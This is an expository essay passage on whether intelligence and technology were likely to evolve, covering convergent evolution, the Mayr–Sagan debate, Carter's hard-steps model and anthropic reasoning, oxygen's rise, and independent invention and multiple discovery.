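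Genetic evidence complicates the claim that complex eyes evolved independently in different animals. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of fruit fly larvae where it is normally inactive. The adult flies had extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The mouse version of the gene, *Pax6*, also produced extra eyes in flies, and these were fly eyes. So the gene starts eye development, while the fly's other genes determine what kind of eye forms. Octopuses and squid have *Pax6* too. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all these animals already used the gene in making its light-sensitive cells, and that its descendants separately evolved complex eyes from this starting point.

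Camera eyes therefore count as two origins of the lens and the focused image, but not of everything the eyes are built from. This distinction is central to the philosopher Russell Powell's reply to Conway Morris in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). If lineages evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery, the repetition may depend on an ancient accident. Gould could accept any number of such repeats, since a replay of evolution that began before the machinery existed might never produce it. Evidence against Gould has to come from lineages that evolved the same trait without this shared inheritance.

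Some cases come closer to that standard. Warnowiids, a group of single-celled plankton, have an eye with a lens, a retina-like body and a cornea made of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. This eye can't owe anything to the way animal embryos build theirs. Insect smell receptors cross the cell membrane seven times, as those of other animals do, but Conway Morris reports that the insect receptors have a completely separate origin.

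Repeated evolution can be more or less independent, even in closely related species. *The Genomics of Convergent Adaptation to Intertidal Gravel Beaches in Mediterranean Clingfishes* (2026) describes small fish that repeatedly evolved a slender and a stout form. The researchers found no large-scale convergence in their genomes, but fish with the same form shared a stretch of DNA around one gene. The review *From few to many* (2026) treats repeated evolution as a continuum.

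### Intelligence in mammals, birds and octopuses

Apes, elephants and dolphins all solve problems well, and large brains evolved separately in their ancestors. Chimpanzees make tools and carry them to where they will need them. Corvids (crows, jays and their relatives) and parrots have comparable abilities. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, which prefer worms to peanuts, hide some of each. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for the worms four hours after hiding them but for the peanuts after five days, so they remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In Indonesia, some wild Goffin's cockatoos make several different wooden tools to open a single fruit.

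Octopuses can learn to open jars, and some carry coconut shells to use later as shelters. They are hard to compare with birds or apes, because a test suited to an animal with hands and good social skills may be a poor measure of what a solitary animal with eight arms can do. Training can also distort comparisons among more familiar animals. Conway Morris notes that nearly all the animals that recognise themselves in mirrors have lived closely with people.

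The brains differ much more than the abilities do. The mammalian neocortex, the outer part of the forebrain, is a layered sheet of neurons. Bird forebrains contain clusters of neurons instead, which led anatomists a century ago to suppose that birds acted mostly on reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Bird neurons are also small and tightly packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that large parrots and corvids have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much bigger brains. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and a severed arm can still act by itself.

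### How bird and mammal brains develop

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the circuits that process sight and sound in pigeons and other birds, and found they resembled those in the mammalian neocortex. Both groups could have inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 support separate evolution.

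Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues followed the neurons of these circuits as embryos developed. *Rethinking brain evolution* reports that the corresponding neurons form in different places and at different times in birds and mammals. If both groups had inherited the finished circuits, we would expect the neurons to form in similar ways.

In the other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) catalogued the cells of the chicken's pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, by the genes active in each, and compared them with those of mammals and reptiles. Birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which damp down activity) found in other vertebrates, but most of their excitatory neurons (which pass signals on) have evolved in new ways. According to SciTechDaily, there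 are exceptions in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and the claustrum, a thin structure.

Quanta Magazine's headline overstates these results. The studies concern the origin of circuits, and chickens are not especially good at solving problems. Early birds could have evolved their own sensory circuits long before crows or parrots became clever. Still, the studies make it harder to attribute the intelligence of crows and apes to a sophisticated brain inherited from their common ancestor. As with eyes, both inherited a set of basic parts. Octopus intelligence evolved more independently, since the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had little or no brain.

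Powell thinks such evidence counts against Gould, because complex minds of some sort have evolved in very distantly related lineages. He is much more doubtful that it extends to human technology.

### Problem-solving and cumulative technology

Crows can make hooks, but they have not gone on to develop complex technology such as boats. Human technology is cumulative. People learn techniques from others, improve them and pass on the result, and eventually make things far beyond what anyone could invent alone, such as radio telescopes. Besides intelligence, this requires a species to copy techniques accurately enough that improvements survive, and to have enough contact between generations for learners to acquire them. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, mostly alone, and the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so each octopus has to learn nearly everything for itself.

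Other animals show simple forms of accumulation. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. Over several "generations", the routes became more efficient than those of birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that some bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although no bee had solved it unaided. But a pigeon's route can improve only until it is nearly straight. As far as anyone knows, only the human lineage, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct relatives, has kept adding new techniques to old ones without an obvious limit.

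Conway Morris insists that the mental gap between people and other animals is real, and larger than most biologists suppose. This is in tension with his case for inevitability, because the larger the gap, the less we can infer from the intelligence of crows about the chance of something like a human evolving.

### Mayr and Sagan on the single case

In 1995 Mayr and Sagan debated whether knowing of only one technological species shows that such species are improbable. Their exchange appeared in a newsletter on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* reprinted it in 1996.

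In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr estimated that Earth had produced perhaps 50 billion species, only one of which had the intelligence to found a civilisation. Such intelligence never evolved in bacteria, despite their billions of years and many lineages, or in any fungus or plant. Among dozens of major animal groups, it evolved only in the one that includes vertebrates. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. Mayr concluded that high intelligence must either bring little advantage or be extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

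Sagan replied that the right question was how often evolution produces anything that can build a radio telescope, whatever its body or chemistry. Each route to such a creature may be very unlikely, but there may be a great many routes. He also objected to Mayr's list of failures, since people descend from bacteria-like cells, so a bacterial lineage did lead to intelligence by way of animals. This weakens Mayr's count, because lineages that share ancestors are not independent trials.

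Sagan's best point was that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence depends on successes per planet, while Mayr had counted successes per species. If Earth is a fair sample, other habitable planets also have enormous numbers of species, and at least one species on each becomes technological. If every species independently had a one in 50 billion chance of becoming technological, a planet with 50 billion species would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If each species' chance were a thousand times smaller, the planet's chance would be about 0.1%. We can't tell from one success on one planet which is closer to the truth, especially since a planet with no successes would have nobody to ask the question.

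Mayr answered that there was no evidence of other planets populated by species. Sagan replied that both of them were extrapolating from a single planet, so Mayr could not accept the method for his own conclusion and reject it for Sagan's. Sagan was right, but his point undermines his own optimism as much as Mayr's pessimism, and he conceded that his own arguments were not compelling.

Sagan was less convincing when he wrote that, all else being equal, it is "better to be smart than to be stupid", and that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence. All else is not equal if a brain uses more food than it helps an animal obtain, and *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* calls the evidence for this trend weak. Sagan also argued that asteroid impacts would eliminate civilisations without radio technology. Mayr asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could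 have been selected for electronic skills. Impacts might remove civilisations without radio, but they would not help anyone invent it.

Mayr also noted that only one of at least 20 human civilisations had developed radio, but Sagan asked whether the Aztecs might eventually have done so if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. A successful competitor can prevent others from doing the same, so a single success doesn't show that the others would have failed. Something similar seems to happen among anoles, which rarely evolve the same type twice on one island, probably because the first lizards to fill a niche keep others out.

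By the end, Mayr said he was discussing only the chance of detecting extraterrestrial intelligence, not whether it exists. Sagan wanted to settle the matter by searching. In 1982 he had organised a petition in *Science*, signed by Gould among others, stating that only observation could provide a significant test.

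## Estimating how likely human intelligence was

Neither Mayr nor Sagan could estimate a probability from one planet, partly because anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did. Imagine two universes, each with a trillion suitable planets. Intelligence evolves on one planet in ten in the first universe and on one in a billion in the second, so the first has 100 billion planets with intelligent life and the second has a thousand. In both universes, everyone who asks will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so they can't use that fact to work out which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. The effect also matters for the argument that artificial intelligence is feasible because human intelligence evolved, since evolution may have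 needed extraordinary luck.

Our existence gives us a little evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider a universe with many suitable planets, each equally likely to produce observers. With a million planets, the probability that observers exist anywhere is 0.1% if each planet's chance is one in a billion, so our existence is evidence against values that low. But the probability is almost 100% if each planet's chance is one in ten or one in a thousand, so our existence can't help us choose between those values.

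Some philosophers disagree. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, so we should favour the first universe over the second by 100 million to one. Brewer and colleagues think such conclusions are too strong. They show that, under a closely related rule, someone who had spent their whole life in a prison cell could become almost certain that life is common in the galaxy, just from knowing that they themselves exist.

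Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, also thinks that our existence is evidence, in this case that life starts easily on Earth-like planets. One of his arguments compares the origin of life to conception. Suppose half of couples use contraception, and the chance of conceiving in a year is 1% with it and 85% without it. Anyone who exists was then probably (99%) conceived without it. That is correct, because both kinds of couple exist and most children come from those who don't use contraception. But if life is hard to start, it is presumably hard to start on every Earth-like planet. There would then be no easier group of planets that we probably came from, and all observers would live on planets where life started by luck.

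### Carter's hard steps

We may learn more from when intelligence evolved than from the fact that it did. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and gravity, which have no obvious connection with the speed of evolution. If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster, we should expect to live on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a strange coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer. Intelligence would then never evolve on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would have to appear before the star made the planet uninhabitable.

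Whitmire uses radioactive nuclei to illustrate how unusual such coincidences can be. Of about 3,000 kinds, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows whether the waiting times for evolutionary transitions vary as much.

A hard step is a transition that human-like intelligence requires and that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares it to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

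Suppose a hard step happens at a rate *λ*. Because *λ* is small, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about *λt*. If two steps are needed, the chance that both events fall within time *t* is about *λ*₁*t* × *λ*₂*t*, and they fall in the right order half the time, which gives *λ*₁*λ*₂*t*²/2. For *n* steps the chance is about *λ*₁*λ*₂…*λ*ₙ*t*^*n*/*n*!. This grows as *t*^*n*, so doubling the time available makes five hard steps 32 times as likely.

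Among planets that complete all *n* steps within their habitable window, *T*, the fraction that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*, because the rates cancel out. The steps behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. These points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The *k*-th step therefore falls on average at *kT*/(*n* + 1), and the last one at *nT*/(*n* + 1).

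Suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and must complete two steps, one with an expected wait of 50 billion years and the other of 5 trillion. The second is a hundred times harder, but on the planets that complete both, each takes about 2 billion years on average, so their inhabitants could not tell from the dates which step was harder.

The best-fitting number of hard steps is roughly the time already used divided by the time left. If intelligence appears halfway through the window, the best fit is one step. If it appears 80% of the way through, the best fit is four, since 80 divided by 20 is 4. In 1983 Carter thought Earth had about another 5 billion years, which suggested one hard step, or perhaps two. In later climate models, the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life in only about a billion years. With 5 billion years used and one left, the best fit is five steps,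 and Carter's revised range was four to eight.

The estimated number of hard steps may have to come down again. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) cites a recent estimate that life on Earth has 1.8 billion years left, up from an older estimate of 0.9 billion. Earth has had oceans for about 4.4 billion years, so the older figure gives about five hard steps and the newer one only two or three. The date when intelligence arose on a single planet is also weak evidence for any particular number, because even with only one hard step, a fifth of the planets where intelligence evolves would reach it in the last fifth of their habitable period.

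Carter also looked at the timing of the proposed steps, which after the origin of life were photosynthesising bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. The gaps between these five range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, and Carter took the fairly even spacing as support for six steps in all. If anything, the spacing is more even than the model predicts, because the model implies equal gaps only on average, and four random gaps would be this similar only about one time in 25. The regularity may come from the way people draw up such lists, since they tend to treat events that happened close together as one step.

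### What the dates imply about the odds

Carter's formula assumes that some steps were hard and estimates how many. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how long each of four transitions, chosen in advance, should be expected to take: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

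They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible answer (the prior) and updates it with data. For each transition, they allowed any expected waiting time between a few minutes (about as fast as bacteria can divide) and 10 billion billion years. They gave every tenfold range within these limits the same probability. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times fitted the fossil dates. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the result by the probability that all the transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

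In one version with all four transitions, the prior gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. The update lowered this to 0.03% and raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10^24 from 29% to 89%. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and we may be alone in the observable universe.

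The team's evidence against short waiting times is much stronger than their evidence for extreme rarity. A transition that took a billion years on Earth probably doesn't have an expected waiting time of a million years. But once expected waits are much longer than Earth's lifetime, the dates fit a trillion years and a billion billion years equally well, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest expected wait the team allowed. With three transitions, they would have had to limit each expected wait to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet's chance of success exceeds one in ten. They call such a limit unrealistic because the chemistry behind some transitions might have required an extremely rare combination of events, though nobody knows whether it did. The team also found that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion, but they reject it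 partly because it would make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical evidence.

The origin of life may not have been a hard step. Kipping compares two hypotheses, that life usually starts quickly on planets like Earth and that it usually starts slowly, allowing for the possibility that we are here only because it started early. If life appeared a time *t* after the oceans formed, on a planet habitable for a time *T*, the odds in favour of the quick-start hypothesis are at least *T*/(2*t*), provided *T* is long enough. A recent study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. With *T* at 5.3 billion years, this date gives odds of about 13 to 1. The oldest widely cited fossils, from 3.7 billion years ago, give odds of less than 4 to 1.

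If the two hypotheses were equally likely initially, odds of 13 to 1 still leave about a 7% chance that life usually starts slowly. Brewer and colleagues likewise conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out pessimistic answers, and *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) still applies Carter's argument to the origin of life. Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that Earth-like conditions may be rare. Even if life starts easily, any of the later transitions could have been hard.

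### Did intelligence have to wait for oxygen?

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest several in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The most important is the slow rise of oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere by about 2.2 billion years ago but did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago.

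Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9% or so of its history. On this view, humans evolved late in Earth's history because the planet was unsuitable for them until recently, and no step in their evolution needs to have been improbable.

Other transitions may also have depended on changes in the environment. Cells with a nucleus probably needed a little oxygen, and animals needed more, though researchers dispute whether a shortage delayed them. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may not have been able to evolve until the oceans cooled below about 70°C, but many climate modellers doubt that the oceans were ever that hot while there was life in them.

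This explanation works only if oxygen was likely to rise in time. Carter already suggested in 2007 that its rise was a hard step or the result of one, since living things produced the oxygen. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen eventually reaches modern levels once photosynthesis exists, without any further lucky event. They accept that if its rise was improbable, a version of Carter's model with geological hard steps would still hold. They also need to explain why the rise took billions of years, a large part of the time that the Sun will keep Earth habitable. They suggest that Earth may have been slow, and that other planets could gain oxygen much faster.

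Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea. They assumed that one transition couldn't happen until there was enough oxygen, which they dated to 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made short waiting times more probable, but the analysis still gave a probability of more than 60% to rates so low that a planet would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligence. That figure again depends on allowing extremely long waiting times. If a lack of oxygen delayed intelligence, our late arrival is much weaker evidence for hard steps, but the delay doesn't show that the steps were easy.

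### Three readings of a one-off event

The idea of hard steps also has support from biology, because some of the transitions seem to have happened only once. Biologists call these evolutionary singularities, a term unrelated to the technological singularity. Mills and colleagues examine five candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They consider three reasons why each might appear only once.

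The simplest explanation is that the transition to cells with a nucleus was improbable. Eyes evolved many times, but all living things whose cells have a nucleus descend from a single ancestor. That ancestor arose when one simpler cell ended up inside another. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain why this may have been so difficult. Today, only cells with a nucleus have the machinery to swallow other cells, so it is unclear how the first host took in the other cell. The host then had to survive disruptive pieces of DNA from that cell before it had evolved defences against them.

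Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have prevented others from following. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models this for phototrophy, the ability to live on light, which evolved in only two forms. One form uses chlorophyll in a large protein complex and captures a lot of energy from each particle of light. The other uses a much smaller protein that captures less energy per particle but more for its size in bright light. In the model, chlorophyll does better in dim light and the small protein in bright light. A crude new system would therefore face a superior competitor at every brightness, and would probably disappear before it could improve. The model can't show how often new systems have arisen, but it shows that a trait could be fairly easy to evolve and still be found only once or twice.

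A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to evolve. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it. Any new form of life would now also have to avoid being eaten or outcompeted by organisms that have had billions of years to adapt.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may similarly have eliminated other species that were evolving human-like intelligence, perhaps including the Neanderthals. But competition from humans can't explain why, as far as anyone knows, no land animal built a civilisation before humans existed, even though there had been enough oxygen for hundreds of millions of years. Either human-like intelligence needed some other condition that arose only recently, or at least one step towards it was improbable.

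The third explanation is that a transition happened several times, but evidence of the other cases has disappeared. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, the unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. Vermeij found that the supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely to be more than 540 million years old.

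Vermeij attributed this to lost evidence. If two related lineages evolved the same trait long ago, so many genetic changes may have accumulated since then that biologists can no longer tell the lineages apart. Small groups can also die out without leaving fossils. To see how often repeated innovations occur in small groups, he looked at traits that had evolved fairly recently, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Among the groups with a fossil record that had independently evolved such a trait, 50–75% contained five or fewer species. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, he concluded that convergence has probably been common throughout the history of life.

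The single-celled organism *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how biologists could miss a second case of an evolutionary event that seems unique. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and several groups of algae took in a photosynthesising bacterium, whose descendants became the chloroplasts in plant cells. Biologists widely regarded this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* took in a photosynthesising bacterium from a different lineage only about 90–140 million years ago. Its descendants now depend on proteins that the host makes and sends to them, as true cell components typically do. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that chloroplast-like structures had evolved twice.

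*Paulinella* undermines the assumption that an ancient transition with one surviving lineage must have happened only once, but Vermeij's age pattern could have a cause other than lost evidence. Later innovations build on basic ones such as the genetic code, so these had to come early whether they were easy or hard to evolve. Lost evidence is also a weaker explanation for the apparent uniqueness of human intelligence, because human intelligence is recent. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognisable trace. An earlier civilisation is therefore hard to rule out, although the missing trace is not evidence that one existed.

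Mills and colleagues argue that something like humans may be a probable result of the way life and a planet change together. They deny that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable, and they do not claim to have falsified Carter's model.

### Observations that could separate the models

Telescopes may eventually provide some of the evidence that Sagan wanted. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have atmospheric gases that indicate life. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, many planets should show signs of life but few should have much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, oxygen and signs of technology should both be common on planets old enough for each.

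Researchers could work out what conditions each transition required and when those conditions first existed on Earth. If transitions repeatedly followed soon after they became possible, that would support the environmental explanation. Long delays would support the hard-steps explanation, especially for transitions that no earlier lineage could have blocked. Finding a second independent origin of a transition would be even more informative, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that it would rule out extremely long expected waits for that transition. Life on Mars would count if it were unrelated to life on Earth, though they predict that any life there would share our ancestry. An easy chemical route to life or to cells with a nucleus would also be evidence against their model.

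Red dwarf stars offer another test because they can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of success grows as *t* to the power *n*, so two hard steps would be about 40,000 times as likely on a planet that stayed habitable that long. Almost all observers should then live around red dwarfs, unless something makes those planets unsuitable. Since we don't, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than Earth. The prediction assumes that we are typical of all observers who will ever live. The universe is only about 14 billion years old, so most observers around red dwarfs would not exist yet.

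Even if astronomers found thousands of oxygen-rich planets, they would not know how often the animals on them, if any, developed technology. They would have to detect the technology itself, and so far they have searched for only a tiny fraction of the possible signals.

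## How often technologies have been invented independently

As far as anyone knows, only one species has built a radio, but people have often invented the same thing more than once. Sociologists use the term *multiple* for a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently. Multiples are the technological counterpart of convergence, and can likewise be taken as evidence that the result would have come about whoever did the work. Some writers extend this inference to advanced AI.

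Ogburn and Thomas (1922) published the classic list of independent inventions, with 148 examples, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their question about the electric railroad, which had six claimants: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

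Other cases on the list are weaker. Its five inventors of the steamboat include the marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Robert Fulton, whose boat ran in 1807, so news of the first boat had plenty of time to reach Fulton. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. That count also depends on the definition, because people made a filament glow in a glass vessel dozens of times, but far fewer made a bulb that lasted long enough to sell.

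The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas, proposing in a 1961 passage quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. Merton thought that somebody else would usually have made these discoveries too, but stopped on learning that the work was done. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for this view, since people who hurry to publish presumably believe that somebody else is close behind.

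Merton's claim is very hard to test, because a discovery made by two people supports it, and a discovery made by one is treated as something others would have found if it hadn't already been made known. His best evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, who left important work on electricity unpublished in the eighteenth century. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. Cavendish's secrecy worked like an accidental replay of history, since it removed the first discovery and let the others continue their work.

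Merton (1963) also stated the conditions more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. This claim covers only the last step and leaves open whether the knowledge, tools and attention were bound to arrive.

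### Aluminium and the telephone

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, found the same cheap way to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Hall first produced the metal on 23 February, and Héroult applied for a French patent on 23 April. These documented dates are two months apart, though Kelly includes the case among discoveries made within about a month of each other. Hall applied for an American patent only in July, but he won the priority dispute there by proving the February date.

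Hall and Héroult invented the process independently, as neither knew of the other's work, but they had similar starting points. Héroult had read a book on aluminium by the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had already used cryolite in making the metal. Hall's chemistry teacher had studied in Germany and met one of the first people to isolate aluminium. Improved dynamos had also just made large electric currents affordable.

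The telephone is a less clear case. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* recounts that Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours on 14 February 1876, and that the legal dispute ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Neither man had yet transmitted intelligible speech when Bell submitted a full patent application and Gray submitted a caveat, which gave notice of an invention he still intended to complete.

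Bell first transmitted intelligible speech on 10 March 1876, using a wire that moved in acidic water, a design similar to the one in Gray's patent caveat. Bell later admitted knowing that the caveat had something to do with a wire vibrating in water, and the patent examiner gave contradictory sworn statements about how much he had told Bell. The courts upheld Bell's patent, but it remains doubtful that the two men worked independently. Philipp Reis's transmission of music and some barely intelligible speech in Germany in the 1860s is better evidence that the telephone was likely to be invented.

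### How many discoveries does nobody make?

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the discoveries that nobody made, much as lists of convergent traits leave out the lineages that never evolved them. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate how many discoveries are missing. He pictured 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some people would reach for the same apples, leaving others that nobody reached for.

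If people make discoveries independently and at random, the number who make each one follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is *μ*, the probability that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is *μ*^*k*e^(−*μ*)/*k*!. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% are made once and 26% are made more than once. The figures are about the same if 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of making a particular discovery, since the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

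Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. A Poisson distribution with an average of one predicts these in the ratio 12 to 4 to 1. For 179 pairs, that means about 60 triplets and 15 quadruplets, close to what they found.

On this model, multiples are common even though no discovery was bound to be made. If history ran again, even a discovery that two people had made would have a 37% chance of being missed by everybody. If discoveries were close to certain, multiples should be far more common. If each were made five times on average, only 0.7% would be missed, and 96% would be made more than once.

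The 37% is a model's prediction, not a measurement. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who developed the model further, simulated several versions, including some in which researchers told each other about their successes and failures. The versions produced the same pattern of pairs, triplets and so on, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. The 37% also covers only one generation of researchers. If a second generation searches as hard as the first, the proportion missed falls to 14%, and after a third it is 5%.

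The model also assumes that all discoveries are equally easy. If instead half have an average of two discoverers and the other half are so hard that almost nobody makes them, the overall average is still one and the share of multiples rises to 30%, but 57% of discoveries are never made. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports evidence of such differences in more than 40 million journal articles. Li and colleagues looked for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited them instead of it. Some groups of these papers were far larger than a Poisson distribution would predict. They take their results as support for Merton's main idea, though two papers can replace the same reference without containing the same discovery.

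### Scientists who were beaten to publication

More direct counts give very different impressions of how common multiples are. The management scholar Michaël Bikard wrote an algorithm to find pairs of papers that were published at about the same time and that later authors regularly cite side by side, as people do when two teams share the credit. It found 10,927 pairs, which is a large number but a tiny share of the scientific literature.

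Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* discusses a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who used a database where biologists deposit protein structures. Because a structure can stay confidential until its paper appears, the deposits show when two teams were working on the same protein without seeing each other's results. This happened for only 2.9% of proteins. Yet in a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of academic scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once.

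These findings are compatible, because a scientist with a 3% risk of being beaten on each project has a 60% chance of being beaten at least once in 30 projects.

Fitting the Poisson model to the protein figure gives an average of about 0.06 discoverers per protein, which implies that each structure had a 94% chance of remaining unsolved. That is absurd as a long-term prediction, because biologists choose proteins that nobody has solved, and many would have turned to any structure still missing a few years later. Duplication may therefore be rare because scientists are good at avoiding each other's projects, and it may be common only because they are all using the same new tool.

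### The Americas and Eurasia

The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia come much closer to two separate runs of history than Hall and Héroult, who shared a scientific literature. People entered the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and by about 11,000 years ago rising seas had covered the land route.

Farming, cities and writing each arose independently in the Middle East and the Americas. People in the Middle East were growing cereals by about 10,500 years ago, and people in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago and maize by about 9,000. Cities appeared in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, and large urban settlements appeared in Peru in the third. Sumerian scribes were writing by about 3200 BC, and peoples in Mexico developed their own scripts in the first millennium BC.

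Nobody in the Americas seems to have built a cart before Europeans arrived, even though Mexican potters made small animal figures that rolled on wheels. The usual explanation is that they had no horses or oxen, and llamas are too light to pull a heavy load. That can only be part of the reason, since people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. But Eurasians had carts for some three thousand years before anyone is known to have made a wheelbarrow, so perhaps the wheelbarrow was not such an obvious invention.

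Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived. Andean smiths smelted copper and made bronze, and Inuit hammered tools from meteorites, but extracting iron from ore takes a hotter furnace and a different technique. In Eurasia, ironmaking became widespread about two thousand years after bronze. Bronze came into wide use in the Andes only in the first millennium AD, so the Spanish conquest may have come before Andean smiths had time to develop ironmaking. Sagan made the same point about the Aztecs and radio.

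Kelly notes that people on separate continents invented things in a similar order. Some of that order is almost logically necessary. For example, a city needs a reliable surplus of food. The order varies where there is no such requirement. Hunter-gatherers in Japan made pottery thousands of years before they farmed, while the first farmers in the Middle East had no pottery. The Inca governed millions of people and kept accounts on knotted cords, without a script like those of Mexico or Sumer.

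Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, yet farming began in several distant regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Such similar dates would be an extraordinary coincidence if each region were simply moving through a fixed sequence at its own pace. A warmer, steadier climate with more carbon dioxide for plants probably made farming practical in all of them at about the same time, much as low oxygen may have delayed intelligence until recently. The regions also shared an inheritance of fire, language, stone tools and dogs. The timing of later developments varied more, with writing appearing in Mexico more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia.

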